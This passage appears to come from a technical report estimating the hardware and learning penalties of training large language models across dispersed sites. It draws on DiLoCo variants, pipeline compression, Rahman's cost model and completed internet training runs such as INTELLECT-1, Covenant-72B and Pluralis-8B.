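For a 5-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps and 95% utilisation, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 with 16-bit numbers or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers. A simple calculation suggests that the true 4-bit need is somewhat higher, at roughly 1.4 gigabits a second, because a new fragment of about 0.83 gigabits leaves about every second and all-reduce between eight datacentres moves 1.75 times that amount. The simulator's figure may be lower because it lets two fragments each use the full link at the same time. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of what ordinary training needs.

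The accuracy figures come from real training and closely match the results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, where the decoupled run also included simulated failures. A gap of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, because ordinary training's scores on image tasks varied by more than that between runs.

The most important evidence on the idle penalty is the 12-billion-parameter run across four regions of the United States, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Its eight learners were spread across the Midwest (one), the South (two), the West (three) and the Great Plains (two). Measured by time per step, the team found that the run went at "around the same speed" as the same method with all eight learners in one datacentre. Recordings of chip activity show that each exchange finished within one computing step, so the chips did not have to wait for it. The idle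 penalty from slow links was therefore close to 1.

This comparison uses Decoupled DiLoCo in one datacentre as its baseline, rather than ordinary training there. That probably makes little difference to speed, since the team reports that decoupling does not slow the computing inside a learner. Any learning penalty would be additional.

Douillard also writes in his summary that the system was "more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods". The comparison is with ordinary training across the same four regions over the same slow links. The dispersed run was only about as fast as a colocated one. The research team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large dispersed run with ordinary training would arrange for more bandwidth first.

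How well the result applies to other runs depends on how long their steps take. If the team sent 16-bit numbers, each fragment was about 8 gigabits and took 1.6 to 4 seconds to cross the link once, so the steps must have lasted at least that long. A developer who puts more chips at each site to finish sooner shortens the steps, which leaves less time for the exchange and so requires a faster link for the same model. In the simulations for 5 billion parameters, cutting the step from 5 seconds to 1 raises the necessary bandwidth about fivefold.

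### When failures favour a divided run

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. The DeepMind team simulated how much useful work the chips would still do. In the simplest kind of run, everything stops until the system recovers. An elastic run drops the block of chips containing the broken one and, after a pause of tens of seconds, continues with the rest.

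| Chips | One group, not elastic | One group, elastic | Eight learners | Idle penalty of eight learners against the elastic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 0.90 |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% | 0.83 |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 0.73 |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 0.66 |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |

The published comparison of 88% with 27% uses the run without elasticity as its baseline. The elastic run is a fairer baseline because Google has already described elasticity for its Gemini models.

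Using more learners wastes less hardware but increases the learning penalty, so there is a best number of learners. At 2.4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of about zero for two learners, 6% for four and 25% for eight. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, two learners do useful work 70% of the time and four do so 82% of the time. Together, these figures give a hardware multiplier, relative to one elastic group, of about 0.83 for two learners, 0.75 for four and 0.82 for eight. This is only a rough guide, because the learning penalties come from a different version of DiLoCo and a far smaller model than anyone would train on a million chips. But it suggests that a few large learners would do better than many small ones.

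The advantage disappears in smaller runs. As a rule of thumb, the team found that a system with M learners spends the same share of its time on useful work as a single group with M times fewer chips. Sixteen learners with 150,000 chips in total do useful work 99% of the time, so a single elastic group of about 9,400 chips should do the same. Dividing that group to make it more tolerant of failures would gain almost nothing, and any learning penalty would make the divided run more expensive.

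All of these figures assume one failure per chip per year, a rate the team chose as a harsh test and did not measure in a real cluster. If chips failed half as often, a run with 1.2 million chips would do roughly as well as the 600,000-chip run in the table, and the idle penalty of eight learners would rise from 0.66 to about 0.73. Slower recovery would lower that figure.

The savings also come from dividing the run into independent learners, which can all be at the same site. A developer with 1.2 million chips in one place could run Decoupled DiLoCo there, with useful work happening 88% of the time and much faster links. Compared with that, spreading the chips across sites saves nothing on ordinary chip failures. It helps only with failures that affect a whole site, such as a power cut, which would stop every learner in a single datacentre but only some of them in a dispersed run.

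A dispersed run that tolerates failures can therefore cost less than a tightly coupled one when the run is very large and the developer has no single site that could hold it. It can also use cheap hardware, such as older chips or machines that are available for only part of the day, because learners can differ in speed and can leave and return. The saving then comes from the lower price of a chip-hour, and the run may use as many chip-hours as before, or more.

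## How the multiplier grows with the size of the run

The learning and idle penalties can both be small with a few large sites and good links. This is harder to arrange for larger runs, because each site has to hold a larger model. If the sites are too small, the developer must either train a smaller model than is optimal or split the model across slow links. More compute also usually means more sites, which raises the learning penalty. Rahman's estimate of a threefold cost with links of 100 megabits a second is for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same calculation implies nearly 40 times the colocated hardware cost.

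### Small sites and small models

A site needs memory for the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In ordinary AdamW training this comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

A developer can make up for a small model by training it on more text, but only up to a point. Under the corrected Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model loses about as much from having too few parameters as from having seen too little text. A smaller model loses more from the first, so it has to lose less from the second to reach the same total. If the model is k times smaller than the optimum, the law gives the amount of text it needs, relative to the compute-optimal run, as

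$$\frac{D}{D^*}=\left(\frac{1.951-k^{0.348}}{0.951}\right)^{-1/0.366}$$

Dividing this by k gives the extra compute, which is the size penalty.

| Model size relative to the optimum | Text needed | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| 1/3 | 6.3 times | 2.1 |
| 1/4 | 18 times | 4.5 |
| 1/5 | 70 times | 14 |
| Less than about 1/7 | No amount is enough | – |

The size penalty is small at first and then rises steeply. Suppose each site can hold a model of at most 91 billion parameters, the optimal size for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that scale has no size penalty. Matching a colocated run of 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the optimal size is 290 billion parameters, takes 2.3 times the compute. Matching one of 10²⁶ FLOP is impossible, because the optimal model is ten times larger than the sites can hold. The exact limit is uncertain because it depends on constants fitted to much smaller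 runs.

Developers often want a smaller model anyway, because halving the model roughly halves the cost of using it. Rahman cites an estimate that using a model over its lifetime generally takes between a tenth and ten times as much compute as training it.

Suppose a developer would use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a compute-optimal model and another 10²⁵ to run it. A model half as large needs 1.26 × 10²⁵ for training and 0.5 × 10²⁵ for the same use, so the total falls from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.76 × 10²⁵. With a third of the parameters, the total rises to 2.4 × 10²⁵. This developer would choose a model a little over half the compute-optimal size even in a single cluster, so using sites that can hold a model of that size adds no penalty for model size. The cost multiplier should include only overtraining beyond what the developer would choose anyway.

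### Splitting a model between machines

A developer can divide a model's layers among several machines instead of shrinking the model. In pipeline parallelism, the first machine runs text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next machine. The last machine computes the loss, and gradients travel back along the same chain. The developer cuts each batch into small portions to keep the machines busy, so one machine can work on the second portion while the next works on the first. Some machines still sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

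Unlike DiLoCo's replicas, machines in a pipeline have to exchange data for every token. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives the time per step as

$$T=\frac{2(K-1)\,S\,d\,b\,\rho}{B}$$

K is the number of machines in the chain, S is the number of tokens in a step, and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. Each value takes b bytes, ρ is the share of the data left after compression, and B is the bandwidth. In the paper's example with eight stages, sending the activations takes about 1.9 seconds even after the sender drops 95% of them, while computing takes about 0.1 seconds.

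Slow links matter less for wider models, because computation grows faster with width than communication does. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters and needs about 72d² operations per token in training. For each token, the machine sends d numbers forward and d numbers back. It therefore does about 36d operations per number sent, so doubling the width doubles the computation that can run while each number is being sent. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) calls this the square-cube law and tests it with one graphics chip per stage and links of 500 megabits a second. The table gives the share of time the chips spent computing.

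| Model | No added latency | 100 milliseconds of latency |
|---|---|---|
| Width 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Width 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| Width 12,288, as in GPT-3 | 82% | 60% |
| Width 4,096, three layers per stage, 8-bit activations | 90% | 72% |

At GPT-3's width, the idle penalty is 1.2 without latency and 1.7 with a delay typical of links between continents. These results come from old V100 chips. A modern datacentre chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If it held one layer of that width, it would have to send about 14 gigabits a second to stay busy. Faster chips need faster links, so upgrading the hardware can cancel the improvement from a wider model.

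Ryabinin and colleagues saw this effect in their own system, SWARM, which replaces the fixed chain with temporary ones. Several machines hold each group of layers, and a machine can send its output to any machine that holds the next group. If one machine fails, the others in its group take over its work, and if a group falls behind, machines from other groups move to it. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, this rebalancing kept throughput at 96% of the best possible, compared with 83% without it.

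The next SWARM test used a model in which 16 layers share one set of parameters, so it has 1 billion parameters but takes as much computing as a normal model with 13 billion. Slow T4 chips reached 92% of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, and faster A100 chips reached 66%. With layers that do not share parameters, the figures fell to 46% and 32%, giving idle penalties of 2.2 and 3.1.

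### Compressing activations

Compressing activations is harder than compressing the updates in DiLoCo. Errors in the replicas' updates partly cancel when the replicas average them, and error feedback can send the missing part later. In a pipeline, each stage uses the compressed output of the previous one as its input, so an error affects every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. In the paper's tests, sending only the largest numbers, rounding and other standard compression methods all failed at a target of 100-fold compression.

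Their own method, first published under the name Protocol Models, restricts certain weight matrices so that most of the activation can vary in only 40 directions instead of 4,096. The sender transmits 40 numbers per token, and the receiver reconstructs the rest from a shared table and the token's identity. The transfer loses no information, but the restriction changes the model itself, which may learn less well as a result.

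With compression, a 2-billion-parameter model processed 592 tokens a second over links of 80 megabits a second, compared with 603 in the centralised setup. Without compression, it processed 36. An 8-billion-parameter model spread over four regions, with links of 60 to 350 megabits a second, trained as fast with compression as it did in one region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

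The idle penalty is near zero partly because the baseline is slow. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on the same type and number of chips, and their centralised run processed 7,530 tokens a second, compared with the baseline's 603. At the baseline's speed, the data for each token has about 12 times as long to arrive before the chips sit idle.

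ResBM puts small trainable layers on both sides of each link, one to compress the activations and one to expand them. At 80 megabits a second and 128-fold compression, it processed 6,795 tokens a second, an idle penalty of 1.1 relative to a baseline with a much faster connection. After 26 billion tokens, its perplexity was 21.77, almost the same as the uncompressed model's 21.75. But Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed model with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW. In the tests by Belilovsky and colleagues described earlier, switching from AdamW to Muon in ordinary training had the same effect as using about 1.6 times the compute. If the gain is similar here, compression has a learning penalty of about 1.6 that doesn't show up in the comparison.

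In an independent test, *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) found clearer degradation. They trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens, and Subspace Networks did substantially worse than uncompressed training. Their own method, in which each stage learns which directions to send, stayed within about 0.08 of the uncompressed loss with 150 million parameters, four stages and 16-fold compression. If the uncompressed loss was around 3, as is typical at this size, closing that gap would take about 70% more compute, though they describe the degradation as negligible. Larger models may lose less, as they do with DiLoCo, but no one has shown this for compressed activations.

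Splitting a model is also commercially attractive because no participant needs a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes periodically changing the parameters at stage boundaries so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. A project could then charge for access and pay its contributors. The changes add only 1.6% to training time.

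### Training the pieces separately

BlockTrain, a method from the company Spheroid Labs, avoids exchanging activations during training altogether by having each machine train one block of layers on its own task. The machine adds noise to a numerical representation of the right answer, and the block learns to recover the answer from the noisy version and the preceding text. Different blocks learn to handle different amounts of noise. When the model runs, it starts from pure noise, and each block in turn removes some of it. Machines that train the same block average their updates, much as in DiLoCo, but only for that block.

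In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) tested this on a small model that predicts text one byte at a time. The model reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. Splitting the model more finely raised the loss. In short runs of a 12-layer model, the loss was 2.20 with three blocks and 2.73 with twelve. The learning penalty would therefore be largest on the smallest machines, where the method would be most useful. The only evidence so far is this company paper, and the model it tested is far too small to support predictions about large runs.

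### Combining the penalties

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, built the one published model that combines all the penalties. Its main output is the amount of colocated compute that would teach a model as much as the dispersed run does. To get this, Rahman multiplies the operations the chips actually perform by an efficiency factor:

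$$\eta=\eta_H\times\eta_{\text{comp}}\times\eta_{\text{rep}}\times\eta_{\text{act}}$$

- η_H covers the interval between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so an interval of 50 steps gives 0.91. In most of the runs this factor costs 2 to 10% of the compute.
- η_comp covers compressed updates and is 0.99 at 150-fold compression.
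- η_rep covers the differences between replicas. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually matters most.
- η_act covers compressed activations and applies only if sites split the model between them.

The learning penalty is 1/η. A separate factor, χ, covers the size penalty and comes from the Chinchilla law. Neither η nor χ includes the time chips spend waiting, which is counted only in the amount of hardware the developer has to buy.

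The paper states the threefold ratio only for 10²⁵ FLOP of colocated-equivalent compute, but its cost table makes it possible to calculate the ratio at other scales, given a price for the colocated run. Rahman assumes 740 days of training and $25,000 for an H100 chip, multiplied by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, which makes about $50,400. The paper does not state how much of their rated speed the chips achieve, but 40% reproduces the compute totals for all the runs that don't split the model. One colocated chip then performs

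$$1.98\times10^{15}\times 0.4\times 740\times 86{,}400\approx 5.1\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP},$$

so 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million in hardware. The last column also applies Rahman's χ, which turns the ratio into a comparison of models of equal quality.

| Colocated-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Dispersed hardware | Colocated hardware | Ratio | η | Ratio at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
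| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 1.3 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million | $3.4 million | 1.9 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | $31 million | $10 million | 3.0 | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $91 million | $21 million | 4.3 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $441 million | $38 million | 12 | 0.15 | 36 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion | $66 million | 35 | 0.42 | 120 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 | 0.39 | 180 |

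A hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost of a colocated run a hundredfold but the cost of a dispersed run more than 2,000-fold. Up to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio of dispersed to colocated cost is close to 1/η, so the extra cost is almost entirely a learning penalty. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the dispersed run also uses chips that cost more per operation, which nearly doubles the ratio.

For the two largest runs, the efficiency factor η understates the extra hardware needed, because it measures how much the model learns from the operations the chips perform and ignores the time they spend idle. Both runs split the model between sites, so the chips have to wait for activations to cross the slow links for every token. At 10²⁶ FLOP, η is 0.39, slightly better than at 10²⁵, which accounts for only 2.5 times the hardware. The run's $3.8 billion of hardware, running at 40% of its rated speed for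 740 days, could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it does 2.5 × 10²⁶, a fifteenth of that. The ratio of 38 is therefore a factor of 2.5 for less efficient learning multiplied by a factor of 15 for idle chips.

### Equal compute and equal quality

The threefold cost ratio at 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out the size penalty. Rahman's χ for the low-communication run is 0.625, so the model is only as good as one from a compute-optimal colocated run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The colocated run would cost about $6.3 million, which raises the ratio to 4.8.

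Matching the quality of a full 10²⁵-FLOP colocated run would cost even more. In Rahman's table, the $91 million run falls short of that quality and the $441 million run exceeds it, so the cost ratio lies between 9 and 44. This range is probably too high, because the runs in the table are the cheapest for a given amount of compute, and a developer who cared about quality would choose differently. Rahman also calls the adjustment excessively pessimistic for modest overtraining, because developers want some overtraining.

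The result also depends on how the penalties combine. Multiplying η by χ assumes that dispersal raises the loss of an overtrained model about as much as that of a compute-optimal one. Charles and colleagues found roughly this with up to four replicas. If dispersal instead wasted a fixed share of the training text, the corrected Chinchilla law would give a ratio of 3.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 4.8, because an overtrained model learns little from additional text and wasting some of it would matter less.

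### Faster and slower links

Rahman also calculates the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at different link speeds. The ratios in this table use the same colocated price.

| Link speed | Dispersed hardware | Ratio | Ratio at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.8 billion | 280 | 300 |
| 30 Mbit/s | $119 million | 12 | 19 |
| 100 Mbit/s | $31 million | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 300 Mbit/s | $19 million | 1.9 | 4.1 |
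| 1 Gbit/s | $13 million | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Faster links let the sites exchange updates more often, which reduces the learning penalty. At 1 gigabit a second, they do so every two steps instead of every 19, and η rises from 0.37 to 0.82. The improvement is smaller when runs are compared at equal quality, because the cheapest runs at 300 megabits and 1 gigabit a second train a smaller model.

The threefold ratio therefore applies to sites with roughly household-speed connections. Links between medium-sized datacentres, at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, are faster than any in the table. With them, slow communication should add little to the cost of a run this size, and most of the remaining extra cost would come from the size of the sites.

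### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The largest runs in the table have up to 250 times as many replicas, so their factors are extrapolations. Rahman reports substantial uncertainty about the precise values above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimate at 10²⁵ FLOP agrees reasonably well with other evidence. The run uses a few dozen replicas, and the differences between them account for a penalty of about 2.5. Earlier figures for a similar number of replicas include 2.0 at Epoch AI's rate and 2.8 in the larger of the two models that Horoi and colleagues tested. That model was hundreds of times smaller than the one Rahman assumes. If the penalty continues to shrink as models grow, 2.5 is too high.

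The estimate at 10²⁶ is much less reliable. That run has far more replicas than the one at 10²⁵, yet η is slightly higher, apparently because the sites exchange updates every three steps instead of every 19. But in the AdamW tests by Belilovsky and colleagues, exchanging updates frequently removed little of the harm from having many replicas. For the number of replicas in Rahman's run, Epoch AI's rate gives a learning penalty of about 4.5 instead of 2.5, which would raise the hardware ratio from 38 to nearly 70. Newer optimisers might lower the ratio again.

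Compression may also do more harm than Rahman assumes. Rahman bases the value of 0.99 for compressed updates on Covenant-72B, which had no matching colocated run, rather than on the controlled tests by Sarfi and colleagues, which showed larger losses. For activations, Rahman's conservative setting gives an efficiency of 0.56 with eight stages, which nearly halves the quality-adjusted compute of a large run. Janson and colleagues measured a loss gap of 0.08 with only four stages, which corresponds to about the same efficiency, although their model was far smaller.

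Rahman also assumes that all sites finish their work at the same moment and that developers never run out of new text. Both assumptions make the dispersed runs look cheaper than they would be. Rahman estimates that runs at the upper end would need tens of trillions of tokens of text, but dividing the operations in the 10²⁶ run by six times its model size gives about 235 trillion. A developer would almost certainly have to repeat text many times, and the model would learn less from each repetition.

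The length of the run matters as much as its total compute, because a shorter run needs more chips and therefore more sites of a given size. Rahman derives the limit of 740 days, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods, from a scenario in which regulation has slowed AI progress. At current rates of progress, the same formula gives a limit of about 4.5 months. Finishing 10²⁵ FLOP in that time takes the same computing speed as finishing 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 740 days. With the same kind of sites and links, the hardware ratio would probably be between 12 and 35 instead of 3. Larger sites would reduce this ratio, because fewer would be needed and each could hold a larger model.

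## What completed dispersed runs show

Several developers have trained large models over the internet since late 2024, so some of these estimates can be compared with practice. In the best-documented runs that used full replicas, chips spent 83 to 96% of each round computing, but stoppages, discarded work and spare capacity seem to have raised the hardware cost by half or more. The runs are weaker evidence on the learning penalty, because most have no matching colocated run. They are also small, and the largest used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP for which Rahman estimates a threefold cost.

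### Four runs over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how 30 companies and individuals contributed machines in five countries to train Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model. Each group of eight H100 chips trained its own replica with DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps, at 8 bits per number. The run started with four groups and grew to 14.

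Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with DeMo, a method in which sites exchange compressed data at every step. Training its 40 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Only approved participants could join this run or INTELLECT-1.

Covenant AI completed Covenant-72B by March 2026, using SparseLoCo and letting anyone with enough hardware contribute. Lidin and colleagues explain that a validator program tested whether contributors' updates lowered the loss on samples of text, then chose up to 20 updates per round. A blockchain system rewarded the contributors.

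Pluralis Research has completed two public runs in which each machine held only some of the model's layers. In the first, Node0, machines with the same layers exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, Pluralis-8B, in which each machine updated its own copy of its layers. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged a random 5% of the parameters in the background. They also compressed the activations by a factor of 100.

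| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Chips at one time | Up to 112 H100s | 160 or more B200s with all 20 places filled | About 60 contributors' cards, plus 44 Pluralis machines |
| Links | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | Up to 0.5 Gbit/s down and 0.11 up | At least 0.2 Gbit/s down, median 0.7 |
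| Duration | 42 days | At least 91 days | 40 days |
| Reported efficiency | 83–96% of time computing | 94.5% of time computing | 63% of a colocated run's tokens per unit of rated chip speed |

The duration of Covenant-72B follows from its 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds for the exchange.

### Hardware lost to more than slow links

In INTELLECT-1, every round contained 38 minutes of computing, but the machines sat idle for longer when they were further apart because the exchange between them took longer.

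| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Time computing | Idle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 1.04 |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 1.17 |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 1.20 |

Epoch AI rounds the exchange to 7 minutes, which means the chips compute 84% of the time. With 14 groups, an all-reduce of this model at 8 bits per number moves about 150 gigabits. That should take about 300 seconds at 500 megabits a second, the low end of the range for INTELLECT-1's links, and leave the chips computing 88% of the time. The real exchange took over 50% longer. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, and that the private network joining the machines was a bottleneck between continents.

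These percentages cover only normal rounds. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 38 minutes of computing per round, that is less than 25 days of a 42-day run. The exchanges account for one to five of the other days, depending on where the machines were. Stoppages took up some of the rest. Training paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new machine copied the model, and the team once returned to an earlier saved copy after losing four of 12 groups at once. Overall, the run took about 1.7 times as long as its computing required. A colocated run also loses time to failures, so the idle penalty would be somewhat lower than 1.7.

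Covenant-72B had a different, less visible overhead, which was unused work. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round, but the validator used updates from only 16.9. It kept some contributors in reserve to replace any that left, and rejected updates that looked poor or copied. If every contributor did a full round of work, the run used 1.44 times the hardware it needed, or 1.53 times once the exchanges are included. Both figures would be lower if some contributors only pretended to train.

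The 94.5% figure also counts the whole 20-minute window as computing time. Based on the batch size and round length, each B200 performed about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during the window, only about 24% of its rated speed. INTELLECT-1's H100s reached 43% while computing, though that percentage was calculated slightly differently. Some of Covenant's chips may have finished early and waited, or the software may have used them inefficiently.

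For Pluralis-8B, the penalty relative to a colocated H100 run of a similar model is 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The slowest stage of a pipeline limits its speed, and here that was the last stage, which held six layers and also computed the loss. Chips in one of the middle stages were busy only 45% of the time because Avraham and colleagues kept extra machines there so that departures would not slow the run. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the speed stayed near 170,000 tokens a second apart from two brief drops.

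The three hardware penalties are roughly 1.5 to 1.7, not counting any learning penalty, although each was measured in a different way. Better software could remove much of these penalties, since link speed causes little of them.

But the links were adequate partly because the sites were so small. With ten times as many chips at each site, Covenant-72B would finish the same computing in two minutes instead of 20. Because the exchange would still take 70 seconds, the share of time spent computing would fall from 94.5% to 63%, unless training continued during the exchange, as it does in Streaming DiLoCo.

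### Benchmark scores beside colocated models

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B, two earlier dispersed models and three colocated ones on the same seven multiple-choice tests. The FLOP figures are calculated from each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | PIQA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
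|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 44.8 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 43.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 35.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (colocated) | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 44.2 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 (colocated) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
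| LLaMA-2-70B (colocated) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 79.6 | 82.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B used 12% less compute than K2, and did better on three tests and worse on four. LLaMA-2-70B used 75% more compute than Covenant-72B and beat it on five tests, but not on ARC-Easy or MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. Lidin and colleagues call their model "broadly competitive" and acknowledge the comparison is not fully controlled.

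Consilience did much worse. Its MMLU score is no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and it lost to LLaMA-2-7B on every test despite using more than three times the compute. These results should not all be attributed to dispersal. Lidin and colleagues tested a saved copy of the model from a run they describe as ongoing, and it had trained partly on multilingual text and code, which contribute less to English tests of general knowledge. INTELLECT-1 was also trained in a dispersed way, and it beat Consilience on all seven tests with about a fifth of the compute.

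LLaMA-2-7B also beat INTELLECT-1 on every test, with 1.4 times the compute. Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with older colocated models and got mixed results. On their version of MMLU, which gives the model five solved examples first, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. Amber, with slightly less compute, scored 24.5%, and LLaMA-13B, with about 30% more, scored 46.9%. Amber and LLaMA-13B were both colocated, so the 22-point gap between them shows how much scores depend on things other than compute and location. Epoch AI instead compares INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute and overall capability. The match is loose because Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in computer code.

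### Why these comparisons cannot isolate the penalty

The models in the table differ in training data, tokeniser, learning-rate schedule and build date. Developers have become better at filtering web text since LLaMA-2 was built in 2023, and Covenant-72B could use a newer collection. A colocated run with the same data and methods might have beaten both K2 and Covenant-72B by a clear margin.

Covenant-72B's final phase shows how strongly training data can affect a score. For the last 14 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total, its developers used higher-quality text that included instructions, mathematics and code. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. It had been behind K2 and LLaMA-2-70B before this phase, so its lead came from a change of data that was unrelated to where it trained.

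A learning penalty would be hard to see among differences of this size. Under the corrected Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a penalty of 1.5 would raise Covenant-72B's loss by only about 0.012. Under the same law, LLaMA-2-70B's extra training text lowers its loss by slightly more than that. Covenant-72B could therefore have needed 1.5 times as much compute as a well-run colocated model to reach the same loss, and still produced the scores in the table.

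For a controlled test, a developer would need to repeat the dispersed run on colocated chips, with the same text, tokeniser, batch size and number of steps, and equally good tuning. The developer would compare the two models' losses on text neither had seen, and calculate the hardware multiplier from a full record of chip-hours, including stoppages and rejected work. Repeating Covenant-72B this way would take about 340,000 H100-hours at 40% of the chips' rated speed, or two weeks on 1,000 chips. Repeating INTELLECT-1 would take an eighth as many H100-hours.

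Pluralis-8B comes closest to such a test. Avraham and colleagues report that its training loss closely followed that of a centralised reference run and ended within a small margin of it. For a model this size, however, a 1% margin would correspond to roughly 60% more compute under the corrected law. The team also stopped after 60,000 of the 155,000 steps in its learning-rate schedule, while the learning rate was still high. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls, so this one is hard to compare with finished models.

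One decision during the run supports the earlier finding that more replicas make learning less efficient. The last stage was slowing the whole pipeline, but the team chose not to add machines there because it expected copies of those layers to drift further apart and the slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed.

### Servers and household computers

Covenant-72B is poor evidence about what volunteers could do at home, because each contributor needed at least eight B200s, which are among the most powerful datacentre chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one replica of the model takes about 1,160 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of nearly 50 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. INTELLECT-1 also ran on datacentre servers. Both runs are at the small end of the middle group, which consists of medium-sized sites on ordinary internet connections.

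Pluralis-8B is more relevant to home users. Contributors could use only consumer and workstation cards and one comparable datacentre card, the L40S. Of their machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, cards found in expensive gaming computers. But contributors needed 80 gigabytes of system memory and download speeds of at least 200 megabits a second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer, so many of these cards were probably in servers or rented machines.

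The run also depended on Pluralis's own machines, which handled the first and last stages alone and made up part of each of the remaining stages. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of these ever got in. Most of the refused requests came while all 60 places were full, so a shortage of volunteers was not why the run needed Pluralis's machines.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

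All these runs were pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

This work is easier to disperse because writing answers requires no exchange of gradients. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. A copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, while a long answer takes perhaps 50 kilobytes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines can write answers with a copy a few steps out of date, often two to five, so they keep working while the next copy arrives.

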